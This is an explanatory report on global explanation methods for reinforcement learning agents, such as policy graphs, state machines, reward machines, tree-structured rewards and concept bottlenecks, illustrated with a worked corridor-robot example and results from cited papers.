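# Global explanations of reinforcement learning agents: interpretable representations, policy demonstrations and rule-based methods

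## What does it mean to explain an agent's whole policy?

A global explanation of a reinforcement learning agent accounts for its overall strategy across all the situations it may meet, while a local explanation accounts for one decision in one situation. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The method first showed its strength in games and robotics, and Huber, Weitz and colleagues note in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* that researchers now develop such agents for health care and transport too. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. In most modern agents the policy is a neural network, and nobody can tell from its numerical weights what the agent will do.

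### States, actions, rewards and policies

Researchers describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines an MDP with four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function. A state describes the situation on which the agent acts, usually as a list of features such as position or speed. The reward function gives a number for each action in each state. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, add a fifth part, the discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

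At each step the agent observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. A trajectory is the record of one run, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. A policy π can be deterministic, with one action π(s) for each state s, or stochastic, with a probability π(a|s) for each action a in state s. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

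The agent starts out knowing neither the rewards nor the transitions, so it has to estimate Q-values from experience. One standard method, Q-learning, corrects its estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Each update moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Once the estimates are good, the agent can take the action with the highest Q-value.

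### The corridor robot

For example, suppose a robot is in a corridor with six positions, numbered from left to right. The robot either has a key or doesn't. A light in the corridor is red, green, blue, yellow or white, and its colour stays the same for the whole run. This gives 6 × 2 × 5 = 60 states. The robot can move left, move right or wait. Moving left at position 1 picks up the key, and moving right at position 6 with the key opens a door, which ends the run and earns a reward of 1. All other rewards are 0, and γ is 0.9.

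The robot's policy is to go left without the key and right with it, with one exception. At position 4, holding the key under a red light, it waits forever. Written out in full, the policy is a table of 60 rows, and rows that share an action collapse like this:

| Key | Position | Light | Action | Rows covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | any | any | left | 30 |
| yes | any except 4 | any | right | 25 |
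| yes | 4 | any except red | right | 4 |
| yes | 4 | red | wait | 1 |

Under a green light, a robot that starts at position 3 without the key needs nine moves to open the door, for a return of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Under a red light, the return from the same start is 0 because the robot gets stuck on its way back. The Q-values show that waiting at position 4 with the key and a red light is a mistake. Moving right has a value of 0.81, since the robot would then carry on to the door, while waiting has a value of 0. We can imagine that training left the robot's own estimate wrong for this one state.

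The 60-row table explains the policy completely. Anyone who has it can look up the action for any state and see the fault under the red light. Suppose instead that the people trying to explain the robot have only recordings of its runs, and the light is never red in them. The rule "left until it has the key, then right" fits every recording and is correct in 59 of the 60 states.

No such table is possible for an agent that acts on images. If the robot had a crude camera instead of a list of features, with 10 by 10 pixels that are each black or white, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures, which is more than 10³⁰. According to Milani and colleagues, large or continuous state spaces rule out storing a policy exactly, which is why developers use neural networks to approximate one. Most of those pictures would never occur, but nobody can list in advance the ones that will, and a row of a hundred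 pixel values would mean little to a reader who wants to know about keys and doors. An explanation of such an agent therefore has to be much shorter than the policy and usually has to use different terms from the agent's own input, and either change can lose information.

### One decision or the whole strategy

*A Survey of Global Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Amitai and Amir, 2024) distinguishes global explanations, which describe an agent's overall strategy or behaviour, from local ones, which explain its decision in a specific state of the world. Most work on explaining machine learning developed around classifiers, which make one decision at a time, so its tools are local. A typical tool ranks the features of an input by their influence on the output.

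Baier, Keane and colleagues argue in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that such tools leave out what matters most when decisions come in sequence. Ranking the features behind one action does not show how the action serves the agent's long-term aim, or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. For example, the corridor robot at position 3 without the key walks away from the door. A ranking of features would correctly put the missing key first, but the reader would not learn that the robot is going to fetch the key and will turn round once it has it. Huber and colleagues say that delayed rewards and large state spaces make agents of this kind hard to analyse.

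Amitai (2023), in *Enhancing User Understanding of Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Visual Explanations*, cites a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians preferred understanding the whole model at the start to assessing its decisions one by one. Amitai also appeals to the European Union's data protection regulation to support global explanations, but the passage he quotes concerns an explanation of "the decision reached", which is a local explanation. The two kinds serve different needs, and a local explanation can reveal something a global one misses. At position 4 under the red light, for example, a ranking of features would single out the light, but only if someone thought to ask about that state.

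Some explanations fall between single actions and whole policies. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that explains the policy within a fixed distance ahead of the current state. For a robotic arm lifting a cup, the method would break the task into the stages that the arm aims for. Saulières puts explanations of single stretches of behaviour in their own category, which has 13 works, compared with 90 on single actions and 176 on whole policies.

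The distinction between local and global explanations also becomes less clear when researchers run a local method over many states and present the results together. SHAP, a technique from work on explaining classifiers, gives each feature a share of the credit for an output by estimating how the output changes when that feature is removed from various combinations of features. Saulières lists 13 works that use it to explain actions and six that use it to explain policies, with four works in both lists. In the policy-level versions, researchers compute the shares for every state of one or more runs and plot them over time. These plots are global in coverage, but it is doubtful that they explain a strategy. For the corridor robot, a curve of feature influence would show that the key matters throughout the run, but the reader would still have to work out the errand.

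### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards

A second distinction is when the readable object is created. Developers can train the agent in a form that people can read, such as a small decision tree, or they can train an unreadable network and explain it later, which is called post hoc explanation. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024) uses "interpretability" only for the first, as a property of the model itself, and "explainability" for the second, as something done to a finished model. Others use the terms more loosely, and Saulières applies "explanation" to both.

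Many post hoc methods use a surrogate, a simpler, readable model that researchers train to imitate the original policy. In this procedure, called distillation, they record what the original policy does in a set of states and fit the simpler model to those pairs of states and actions. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate, or any other explanation, matches what the original policy does. Milani and colleagues see two weaknesses in surrogates. First, a surrogate is based only on the states in the example runs, so it may go wrong in new ones, as a surrogate of the corridor robot would if the runs never included a red light. Second, however closely it matches the original policy, the surrogate is still an approximation of it.

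A policy that is readable by design closes this gap, because the agent runs exactly what the reader sees. People may still not understand it. Saulières describes an agent by Varma whose policy consists entirely of logical clauses but is hard to interpret because it needs so many of them. A list of 5,000 rules, for example, would be a faithful explanation but of little use to a reader. Milani and colleagues also warn that some readable forms take newcomers a good deal of effort before they become useful.

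Of the works on interpretable policies that Saulières surveys, 54 train the policy directly and 34 build a surrogate. Surrogates are more common for decision trees, with 17 compared with 10 trained directly. Some post hoc explanations don't need a surrogate. A video of the agent acting, for example, shows the original policy, so each clip is accurate and any distortion comes from the choice of clips.

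### Three families

Amitai and Amir sort global explanations into three main types. The first represents the policy or the underlying MDP in an interpretable form. The second explains the agent's behaviour by demonstrating the policy. The third, rule-based methods, describes the policy as a set of logical rules.

For the corridor robot, a representation might be a diagram with a box for "looking for the key", a box for "carrying the key to the door" and an arrow between them. A demonstration might be a short clip of the robot reaching position 1, picking up the key and turning round. A rule set might have two lines: without the key, go left; with the key, go right. If the explainers build all three from runs without a red light, all three miss the fault. The second rule covers the red state but gives the wrong action there, whereas the clip shows no action for that state, so the viewer generalises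 from what the robot did under green. An inspector can find the rule's error by testing it against the robot, but can't test a guess that the viewer hasn't stated.

Researchers disagree about how much a person should have to work out alone, even in two doctoral projects at the same university, the Technion in Haifa. Amitai, who develops demonstration methods, prefers demonstrations to text and rules because a picture shows the whole scene and the viewer can draw further information from it. Admoni (2026), who develops language-based methods, argues in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that selected clips, rules and trees all leave too much of the interpreting to the user, and proposes written summaries of the agent's strategy instead.

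The families overlap. A decision tree drawn as a diagram is a representation of the policy, for example, but it can also be read one branch at a time as a list of if-then rules. A tree for the corridor robot would test first whether the robot has the key, then whether it is at position 4, then whether the light is red. Its four end points are the four lines of the table above.

Other surveys divide the field differently, which changes what it appears to contain. Milani and colleagues group explanations by the part of the learning agent they address: the immediate context of an action, the training experience and the MDP, or long-term behaviour. They put tree policies in the first group because a tree shows which features led to a given action. Saulières puts them at the policy level, reasoning that their main product is a readable policy and that explanations of single actions follow from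 it. Glanois and colleagues group methods by whether the inputs, the model of transitions and rewards, or the decision-making is readable. Baier and colleagues call for a unified taxonomy across planning, robotics and reinforcement learning, but nobody has produced one yet.

In 2022 Milani and colleagues called explanations of long-term behaviour "less-studied", and their table of representative works lists nine. Saulières, who covers papers up to 2024, finds 176 works at the policy level, nearly twice as many as for single actions. Some of the difference comes from growth in the field, but much of it comes from classification. If Saulières's 88 interpretable policies were counted at the action level, roughly as Milani and colleagues would count them, the policy level would fall to 88 works and the action level would rise to 178.

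| Saulières's heading | Works | Contents | Family, as used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable policies | 88 | 27 trees, 20 hierarchical policies, 14 graphs, 14 rule sets, 8 programs, 6 equations | mostly rule-based; graphs are representations |
| Human-readable MDPs | 49 | 33 readable by construction, 16 that make unreadable states readable | representations |
| Policy summaries | 29 | 13 sets of sequences, 8 sets of critical states, 6 uses of SHAP, 2 comparisons of policies | demonstrations, apart from SHAP |
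| Visual analyses | 10 | 5 toolkits, 3 maps of a network's internal states, 2 sets of plotted metrics | mostly representations |

These figures give only rough proportions. The first row adds up to 89 because the survey's subtotals for surrogates come to 35, not the 34 it states. At least one work, by Sequeira and Gervasio, is counted twice among the policy summaries. More importantly, going by Saulières's remarks, about 30 of the 176 works did not have explanation as their main aim. These include work on hierarchical policies, in which a top-level policy chooses among simpler ones for each subtask, and on object-based descriptions of the environment. They were mostly meant to make agents learn faster or generalise better. Even so, demonstrations are clearly the smallest of the three families by number of works.

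This report classifies explanations by their form. Graphs, readable inputs and internal concepts count as representations. Trees, logical rules, formulas and programs count as rule-based, because each gives an action for any state it covers and someone could run it in place of the agent. A graph mainly shows how one kind of situation leads to another. The distinction can be hard to draw. Saulières's survey puts a graph of grouped states by Topin and Veloso under interpretable policies, but a very similar one by Bekkemoen and Langseth under human-readable MDPs. Both count as representations here.

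## How can a policy be summarised as a graph of grouped states?

A policy graph shows how an agent moves between groups of states. Each node is an abstract state, a group of states treated as one, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. Researchers had already used such groupings, called state abstractions, to give agents a smaller problem to learn. Explaining a policy takes a simpler model than learning one, because the agent's way of choosing actions is already fixed. The model is then a Markov chain, a set of nodes with a fixed probability for each move.

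Saulières lists nine works that build a graph as a surrogate for a trained policy. Researchers usually record the agent's state, action and next state at each step, then sort the states into groups and label each group, for example with the action that the agent takes there. Each arrow in the graph gives the probability of moving from one group to another, which they calculate by counting the steps that make that move and dividing by all the steps that start in the first group.

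For example, suppose the corridor robot always starts without the key, at a random position, and the light is never red. The simplest grouping has two nodes, "no key" and "key". The robot needs one move to get the key from position 1 and six from position 6, so it spends 3.5 steps on average in the "no key" group. Only the last of these steps leaves the group, so the arrow from "no key" to "key" has a probability of 1/3.5, or about 0.29 per step. The trip to the door always takes six moves, so the arrow from "key" to the open door has a probability of 1/6, or about 0.17.

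This small graph conveys the robot's strategy of fetching the key and taking it to the door, but it gets the timing wrong. Its arrows imply that the door opens one step after the robot takes the key in 17% of runs, but the robot always needs six steps. The graph gives exactly six steps a chance of only 7%, and fewer than six a chance of 60%. The robot's behaviour is deterministic once it has started. The probabilities appear because the "key" node leaves out the robot's position, which determines when the door will open.

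Splitting the "key" node into stretches of corridor reduces the error:

| Nodes for "key" | Chance of leaving a node, per step | Earliest possible opening after taking the key | Chance of exactly six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all six positions) | 1/6 | 1 step | 7% |
| 2 (three positions each) | 1/3 | 2 steps | 11% |
| 3 (two positions each) | 1/2 | 3 steps | 16% |
| 6 (one position each) | 1 | 6 steps | 100% |

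The predicted arrival time improves slowly and is correct only when every position has its own node, which makes the graph little more than a drawing of the corridor. All four graphs give the correct action, moving right, for every state with the key. They would therefore score equally on the share of actions predicted correctly, even though three of them give the wrong arrival time for the robot.

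### Abstract policy graphs

Methods differ mainly in how they form the groups. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) would ideally group two states if the agent would go on to take the same actions, with the same probabilities, at every later step. Checking this directly would mean working out the future from every state, so they instead group states by their value V(s), assuming that states with similar values lead to similar futures. V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy, and training usually provides it already.

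Their algorithm needs the policy, the values, a set of recorded steps and a description of each state in yes/no features. It then works as follows:

1. Discard every recorded step in which the current policy would choose a different action. This makes it possible to reuse recordings from training, when the agent still behaved differently.
2. Put the remaining steps into one group per action.
3. Within each group, calculate how much each feature matters for the value.
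4. Split the group that has the most important feature into states with that feature and states without it. Recalculate, and repeat until no feature in any group has an importance above a threshold ε.
5. Count the steps between groups to get the arrows.

For a yes/no feature, the importance is

I = |mean V with the feature − mean V without it| × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of the group's steps that have the feature. The square root makes a feature count for less if almost all the states in the group share it.

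In the corridor, the split by action already separates "no key" from "key". Within the "key" group, the mean value is 0.90 with the feature "position 4 or higher" and 0.66 without it. Half the steps have the feature, so its importance is about 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12. If ε is 0.15, the algorithm stops there and returns the two-node graph. Topin and Veloso set ε to the smallest difference in Q-value between the best and second-best actions. For the robot, that would be about 0.03, low enough to split the "key" group into its six positions. The resulting graph would be accurate about time, but six nodes in a row would be labelled "right".

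If runs with a red light are added, as many as for each other colour, the state in which the robot gets stuck has its own node, because waiting is a separate action. An arrow leads from this node back to itself with a probability of 1. For every five trips with the key there are 27 moves to the right, of which four open the door and one leads to the waiting node. A reader can see that the robot sometimes gets stuck, but this seems to happen by chance.

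Whether the algorithm connects the fault with the light depends on the values it receives. If they are the true returns, every state under a red light has a value of 0. The feature "red light" then has an importance of about 0.25 in the "key" group and 0.18 in the "no key" group, so the algorithm splits both, and the graph shows that the red runs are the ones that end in waiting. If the values are instead the robot's own estimates, which wrongly make waiting at position 4 as valuable as moving on, the importance of the light in the "key" group falls to about 0.04 and the algorithm leaves the group whole. The same errors in the value function that cause a fault can therefore keep the graph from showing the reason for it.

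Topin and Veloso tested the method on an invented manufacturing task, in which the agent makes an item from components that may need components of their own. The state is a list of the items the agent holds, so a task with m items has 2ᵐ states. In one example with eight items, a single node covers every state in which the agent has items 2 and 3. In those states the agent always makes item 1, which needs exactly those two components, so an operator could check the node against the recipe.

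For 15 items, the algorithm correctly classified features as important or unimportant over 93% of the time when it had seen 10% of the non-terminal states, and 98.7% of the time when it had seen 80%. The graphs' predictions of the agent's later actions were consistently correct when the task had no randomness. When whether the agent used up its components was random, the predictions became gradually less accurate for actions further in the future. As the number of states rose from 32 to over a billion, the number of nodes in the graph grew more slowly than the number of items.

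This is good evidence that the algorithm finds regularities where they exist, but the test was favourable. The task has many states that the agent treats identically, and Topin and Veloso kept the task's length close to two actions per item. They computed the policies and values with value iteration, which works through every state, so the results don't show how the algorithm performs with a neural network's approximate values. They also supplied half as many recorded steps as there are non-terminal states, or about 268 million steps for the largest task.

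### Sentences for the nodes

A node that lists the values of a few features may be enough for an engineer, but other people need labels. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for users who don't know reinforcement learning. The user first writes simple statements that can be true or false of a state, such as "the car is moving right". The researchers then record at most 500 of the agent's steps, far fewer than Topin and Veloso used.

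CAPS forms its groups with a clustering algorithm called CLTree. The algorithm scatters artificial points evenly among the recorded ones and trains a decision tree to tell the real points from the artificial ones. The tree learns to draw boundaries around regions where real points are dense, and each region becomes a group. McCalmon and colleagues include the action and the value in each point, since states that look alike do not always call for the same behaviour. Cutting the tree at a lower height merges groups, so one tree gives a series of graphs from coarse to fine. CAPS chooses the height with the lowest total of

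value error + mean action entropy + α × number of groups

The value error is the squared difference between the average value of a group's states and the value predicted for the group from the arrows. Action entropy measures how mixed the actions are within a group, and is 0 if the agent takes the same action in every state of the group. The constant α is the penalty for each additional node. The formula makes the trade-off between accuracy and size explicit, but someone still has to choose α. As printed, the prediction leaves out the rewards that the agent collects on the way, so it would be wrong for the corridor robot's last step, when the robot receives its whole reward.

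To label a group, CAPS keeps the user's statements that are true for more than a set share of the group's states. It joins them with "and" if they tend to occur together and with "or" if they don't. An earlier method by Hayes and Shah kept only statements that were true of every state in the group, and McCalmon and colleagues found that it often produced no label. CAPS's looser rule always produces a label, but the label can be uninformative. In one label for a cart that balances a pole, the cart is moving either left or right and is either on the left or in the middle. The threshold can also exclude rare conditions. Of the 27 moves to the right in the corridor example, three happen under a red light, so any threshold above 11% would drop "the light is red" from the label of the "key" node.

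CAPS does well on Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car at the bottom of a valley is too weak to drive straight up the right-hand hill. In the CAPS graph, the car alternates its actions at the bottom until it is high on the left slope, then mostly stops accelerating and lets its momentum carry it over the right-hand hill. In four of five environments, CAPS graphs matched the agent's actions about as often as the graphs from two earlier methods, or more often. In the fifth, a grid environment, Topin and Veloso's method did better, though it comes close to memorising pairs of states and actions.

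McCalmon and colleagues also tested whether people could use the graphs. Crowdworkers saw a picture of the car and chose the node it belonged to. The researchers then told them the correct node and asked for the agent's next action. With a CAPS graph, 70% of responses had both answers right, compared with 16% for a graph made by the method of Zahavy and colleagues (discussed below) and 3% for one of Topin and Veloso's. The paper's abstract gives 80% against 10%, but those figures cover only the 20 longest responses for each graph.

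The gap is large, but it probably reflects the labels more than the grouping, because the two rival graphs had no text and a picture is hard to match to a node without a description. Workers without any graph predicted the action correctly only 3% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing among three actions. The researchers had picked Mountain Car because its policy is counterintuitive. The study shows that labelled graphs can correct a wrong expectation in a task with just two features. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) later extended CAPS with counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change in a state for the agent to act differently.

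### Grouping by what the policy pays attention to

*ASAP* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2023) groups states only by an attention map, a list of weights between 0 and 1 that shows how much the policy depends on each feature. Bekkemoen and Langseth object to grouping by value because people have no intuitive sense of a state's value, so they can't tell why two similar-looking states with different values are in different nodes. They object to grouping by action because it is circular to explain an action by its group if the method used the action to form that group. They also think that asking users to write statements, as CAPS does, won't work for complex environments.

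The weights come from a masking procedure. ASAP blends each state s with a fixed baseline state b, feature by feature:

masked state = b + weight × (s − b)

A weight of 1 leaves a feature unchanged, while a weight of 0 replaces it with the baseline value. A neural network assigns each state to a group, and each group has its own weights. Training has three goals: the policy should give nearly the same action probabilities for the masked state as for the real one, each state should belong clearly to one group, and the weights should be as small as possible. A feature therefore keeps a high weight only if replacing it would change what the agent does.

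Bekkemoen and Langseth use the start state as the baseline, so the maps can give a feature a weight of 0 even when the policy depends on it. Suppose the baseline for the corridor robot is position 3, without the key, under a green light. In every other state without the key, the robot does what it would do in the baseline, so all the weights can be 0, including the one for the key. A reader could conclude that the key is irrelevant in those states, when the robot goes left because it lacks the key. In the paper's Mountain Car graph, one group likewise has no attention on either feature because the policy acts as it does at the start.

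To test the groups, the researchers assigned each one a single action and used these assignments instead of the policy to play. The table compares the average returns (higher is better) with those of groups formed by clustering the policy network's activations, the outputs of its internal units.

| Environment | Groups | Original policy | One action per ASAP group | One action per activation group |
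|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 5 | −114 | −133 | −114 |
| Cart Pole | 5 | 500 | 500 | 201 |
| Acrobot | 10 | −73 | −96 | −89 |
| Flappy Bird | 11 | 480 | 458 | 2 |
| Swimmer | 10 | 306 | 338 | 310 |

With only 11 groups and one action per group, ASAP played Flappy Bird, a game of steering a bird through gaps between pipes, almost as well as the network. Timing is critical in Flappy Bird. Clustering the activations failed completely there, but did better than ASAP on Mountain Car and Acrobot. On Swimmer, the simplified policy got a higher return than the original, so the two must behave differently, and a high return does not prove that a simplified policy closely matches the original.

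Bekkemoen and Langseth chose the number of groups by hand after several runs, looking for the fewest that still captured the behaviour. The Flappy Bird graph is still not easy to read, with 11 nodes, 12 weights for each node and several possible routes. It also omits arrows with a probability below 2%. They have not tested the graphs on people. ASAP also needs a short list of meaningful features, so it can't explain an agent that acts directly on pixels.

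All these methods explain the agent without changing it. *ATA* (Abstract-Train-Abstract) trains the agent in a way that makes its graph more accurate. It builds on the finding that graphs with larger groups have higher fidelity, meaning that they better predict the action for a given state. This kind of fidelity doesn't depend on timing, so the finding doesn't contradict the corridor example. A larger group is also more likely to include states that the recorded runs missed. ATA trains the agent on abstract states, which leads to larger groups, and then makes sure that all the states in a group have the same action. Developers who already have a trained agent would need to train another one to use ATA.

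### Maps of a network's activations

For agents that play from images, researchers have grouped states by the network's activations. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate Q-values from the screen of an Atari video game. They point out that images that look alike can need different actions. In the submarine game Seaquest, a few pixels show whether the player has rescued a diver. Surfacing with a diver on board refills the air supply, but the player loses a life by surfacing without one. Grouping images by appearance would put these two situations together. The network has to respond to them differently, so its activations are a better basis for grouping.

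Zahavy and colleagues recorded 120,000 game states, each with the 512 activations of the network's last hidden layer. They plotted the states on a map with t-SNE, a technique that reduces long lists of numbers to two or three coordinates and is designed to keep similar items close together. They then coloured the points by features such as the player's position or the number of lives left, looked at the corresponding game images and identified clusters by hand. They interpreted clusters with clear entrances and exits as separate skills that the agent had learned.

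This takes a lot of work and an experienced eye, so Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) automated the grouping in *Visualizing Dynamics*. They modified k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest centre. Their version also considers the two states before and the two after each point in the same run, so that clusters tend to contain unbroken stretches of play. They formed 20 clusters for each game and drew the resulting graph on top of the map.

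In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, one cluster showed the agent carving a tunnel on the left side. Its average image was clear, and most of its exits led to the same place. Other clusters had many exits and blurred average images, and it was hard to say what the agent was doing in them. The Pacman clusters mostly corresponded to areas of the maze. Ben Zrihem and colleagues describe the study as work in progress and had not finished their numerical evaluation. The grouping is automatic, but a person still has to interpret each cluster from its average image.

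In these two papers' graphs, unlike the others, an arrow represents the whole stretch from entering one group to entering another, and is labelled with the average number of steps. The corridor graph would have an arrow of 3.5 steps from "no key" to "key" and one of six steps from "key" to the door. The six is exact and requires no extra nodes. The 3.5 doesn't show that the time depends on the starting position and ranges from one step to six.

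Ben Zrihem and colleagues also used the randomness that grouping creates to choose between graphs. A DQN's policy and the Atari games they used are both deterministic, so a perfect grouping would leave no uncertainty about where each group leads. They ran their clustering 160 times and kept the graph with the lowest entropy, which is the one with the most predictable moves between groups.

### Finite-state machines from networks with memory

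Some agents act on what they remember as well as what they currently observe. They usually have a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. Grouping observations can't fully explain such an agent, because it may respond to the same observation in different ways.

Saulières describes two works, by Koul and colleagues and by Danesh and colleagues, that convert recurrent policies into Moore machines. A Moore machine has a finite number of internal states, each with a fixed output. Here the output is the agent's action, and each new observation moves the machine to its next state.

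*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) outlines the method of Koul and colleagues, who train additional networks to compress the observations and hidden states into short codes and then reconstruct the originals from them. The codes can take only a limited number of values, so each distinct hidden-state code can serve as a node. The researchers then run the agent, record which node follows each combination of node and observation code, and build a state machine from these transitions.

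Ignoring the red light, suppose the corridor robot can't sense whether it has the key. At position 1 it has to move left to pick up the key and then, when it sees position 1 again, move right. A machine with three nodes is enough. The robot stays in "going left" until it observes position 1, then switches to "picking up". After one more step it enters "going right" and stays there until the door opens. In the corridor, this machine would behave exactly as the robot does, reaching the door in six steps, because its arrows depend on what the robot observes instead of on an average over many runs.

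An inspector could also use such a machine to check whether the agent needs its observations at all. If keeping only one arrow out of each node doesn't change the score, the agent is repeating a memorised sequence of actions.

The drawback is that the nodes have no names. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* notes that the machines give some insight into a policy, such as the cycles it contains, but that the compressed observations and hidden states are hard to interpret. For the corridor robot, both would be strings of digits. The reader could see that one string always leads to another and that the action then changes from left to right, but would not know that the robot had picked up a key.

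## Can the agent's inputs, goals and internal concepts be made readable?

Researchers have also tried to describe in readable terms the states an agent acts on, the rewards it learns from and the activations inside its network. Each is only one component, so making it readable doesn't necessarily explain the policy.

### States made of objects and relations

Saulières lists 13 works that describe states as objects and the relations between them. If the corridor robot had a camera, this would replace the pixels with statements like "the robot is holding the key" and "the door is to the right of the robot". A policy written in these terms can also be more general than a table. The rule "with the key, move towards the door" works in a corridor of any length, though the exception at position 4 would still need its own rule.

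Someone has to write the object descriptions, or a program has to learn them from images. In MOREL, a method Saulières describes, a model first learns to predict how objects and the camera move from one image to the next, using images of a random policy playing. This produces a mask, or outline, for each moving object. The agent then uses and refines the model while it learns to play. Goel and colleagues, who developed MOREL, tested it on 59 Atari games. A user can see from the masks which objects are available to the agent, but not how it responds to each one, because the step from objects to actions may still be an unreadable network.

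### Rewards written as state machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed writing rewards as a finite-state machine. At each step, a reward machine receives the events that have just occurred, moves to its next state and gives out a reward. In *Reward Machines*, a later paper, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) use the example of an agent that has to take coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations:

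| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| fetching | reaches the coffee | carrying | 0 |
| fetching | steps on a decoration | end | 0 |
| carrying | reaches the office, no decoration broken | end | 1 |
| carrying | steps on a decoration | end | 0 |

After any other event, the machine stays in the same stage and the reward is 0. Its stages are meaningful because a person wrote them, unlike those of the machines that Koul and colleagues extract from recurrent networks. The agent chooses its actions using both the environment's state and the machine's stage, so the machine can also serve as the agent's memory, for example of whether the corridor robot has already taken the key.

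Reward machines were mainly a way to speed up learning. The 2018 algorithm simultaneously learns a separate policy for each part of the machine. A machine with finitely many states can reward the third visit to a room, but it can't count visits without limit. Someone also has to provide a function that detects the events.

### Rewards learned as trees

People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a reward for it. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) learn the reward from people's preferences and write it as a decision tree. Their method works as follows:

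1. Show a person two recorded runs and ask which is better, and how clearly.
2. Use all the comparisons to estimate a score for each run.
3. Divide each run's score equally among its steps, because nobody knows which steps earned it.
4. Grow a tree that splits the steps by thresholds, such as "distance to the target below 1.16", so that steps in the same leaf have similar scores. The average score in a leaf becomes its reward.
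5. Prune the tree to the size that minimises the error in predicting the preferences plus a penalty α for each leaf.

Each step of a run earns the reward of the leaf it falls in, and the run's learned value is the sum of these rewards. An agent can train on this reward with any standard algorithm.

Bewley and Lecue tried the method on four simulated tasks, using 600 to 620 comparisons per task, which take a person about an hour. When a program made the comparisons using the task's original reward, agents trained on the tree matched an agent trained on the original reward in two tasks and did slightly worse in the other two. With comparisons from 62 people, the results were nearly as good for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole, but agents failed to learn to cross a maze to some food or drive a car to a target.

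The tree for the car shows what went wrong. Its first splits sensibly reward being near the target, but later ones penalise leaving a strip straight ahead of the start and reward facing away from the target. The car always started facing right, and targets in that direction were easier to reach, so most successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead. The tree therefore rewarded driving straight ahead for its own sake, a problem Bewley and Lecue call causal confusion.

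The corridor robot would be an even clearer example. Suppose it always starts without the key, and people compare 12-step recordings and prefer those in which the door opens. The robot fails in every run with a red light and succeeds in all the others. Splitting by the light's colour therefore separates good steps from bad ones perfectly, and the method would return a two-leaf tree that gives a higher reward when the light isn't red. This reward is useless for training because the robot can't change the light, but anyone who read the tree would notice the problem before training started.

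Bewley and Lecue also had one person compare runs while the agent was still learning. In their first attempt at the spacecraft task, they stopped updating the reward after 100 runs. The tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. When they spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the tree penalised falling too fast and the landings became softer.

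A readable reward only shows what the agent was trained for, not what it learned to do. The corridor robot's reward is 1 for opening the door, which doesn't show that the robot gets stuck under a red light. In the car task, Bewley and Lecue compared two late runs by the same agent, both in its top 10% on the learned reward. The car reached the target in one run, but in the other it drove straight ahead with the target behind it. The tree explains why both runs earned a high reward, but someone still has to examine the policy or watch the agent to find out which behaviour to expect from a given start.

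### Policies forced to use named concepts

A concept bottleneck puts readable terms inside the policy. The model first turns its input into a list of named concepts, and everything after that has to work from the list. Researchers developed the idea for classifying images, where the concepts are usually properties of single objects. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapted it for agents, which also need relations between objects. Their agents, called SCoBots, choose an action in stages:

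1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their type, size, colour, orientation, and current and previous positions.
2. Functions written by people calculate relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these values. After training, the researchers distil it into a decision tree.

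A person can guide the agent by removing concepts that seem irrelevant or using concepts to define extra rewards. Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots on nine Atari games and compared them with standard networks that act on pixels. The table gives average game scores over three training runs (higher is better).

| Game | Random play | Human | Pixel network | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided |
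|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 23.1 | 160.7 | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 3,035 | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,336 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
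| Tennis | −23.8 | −8.3 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

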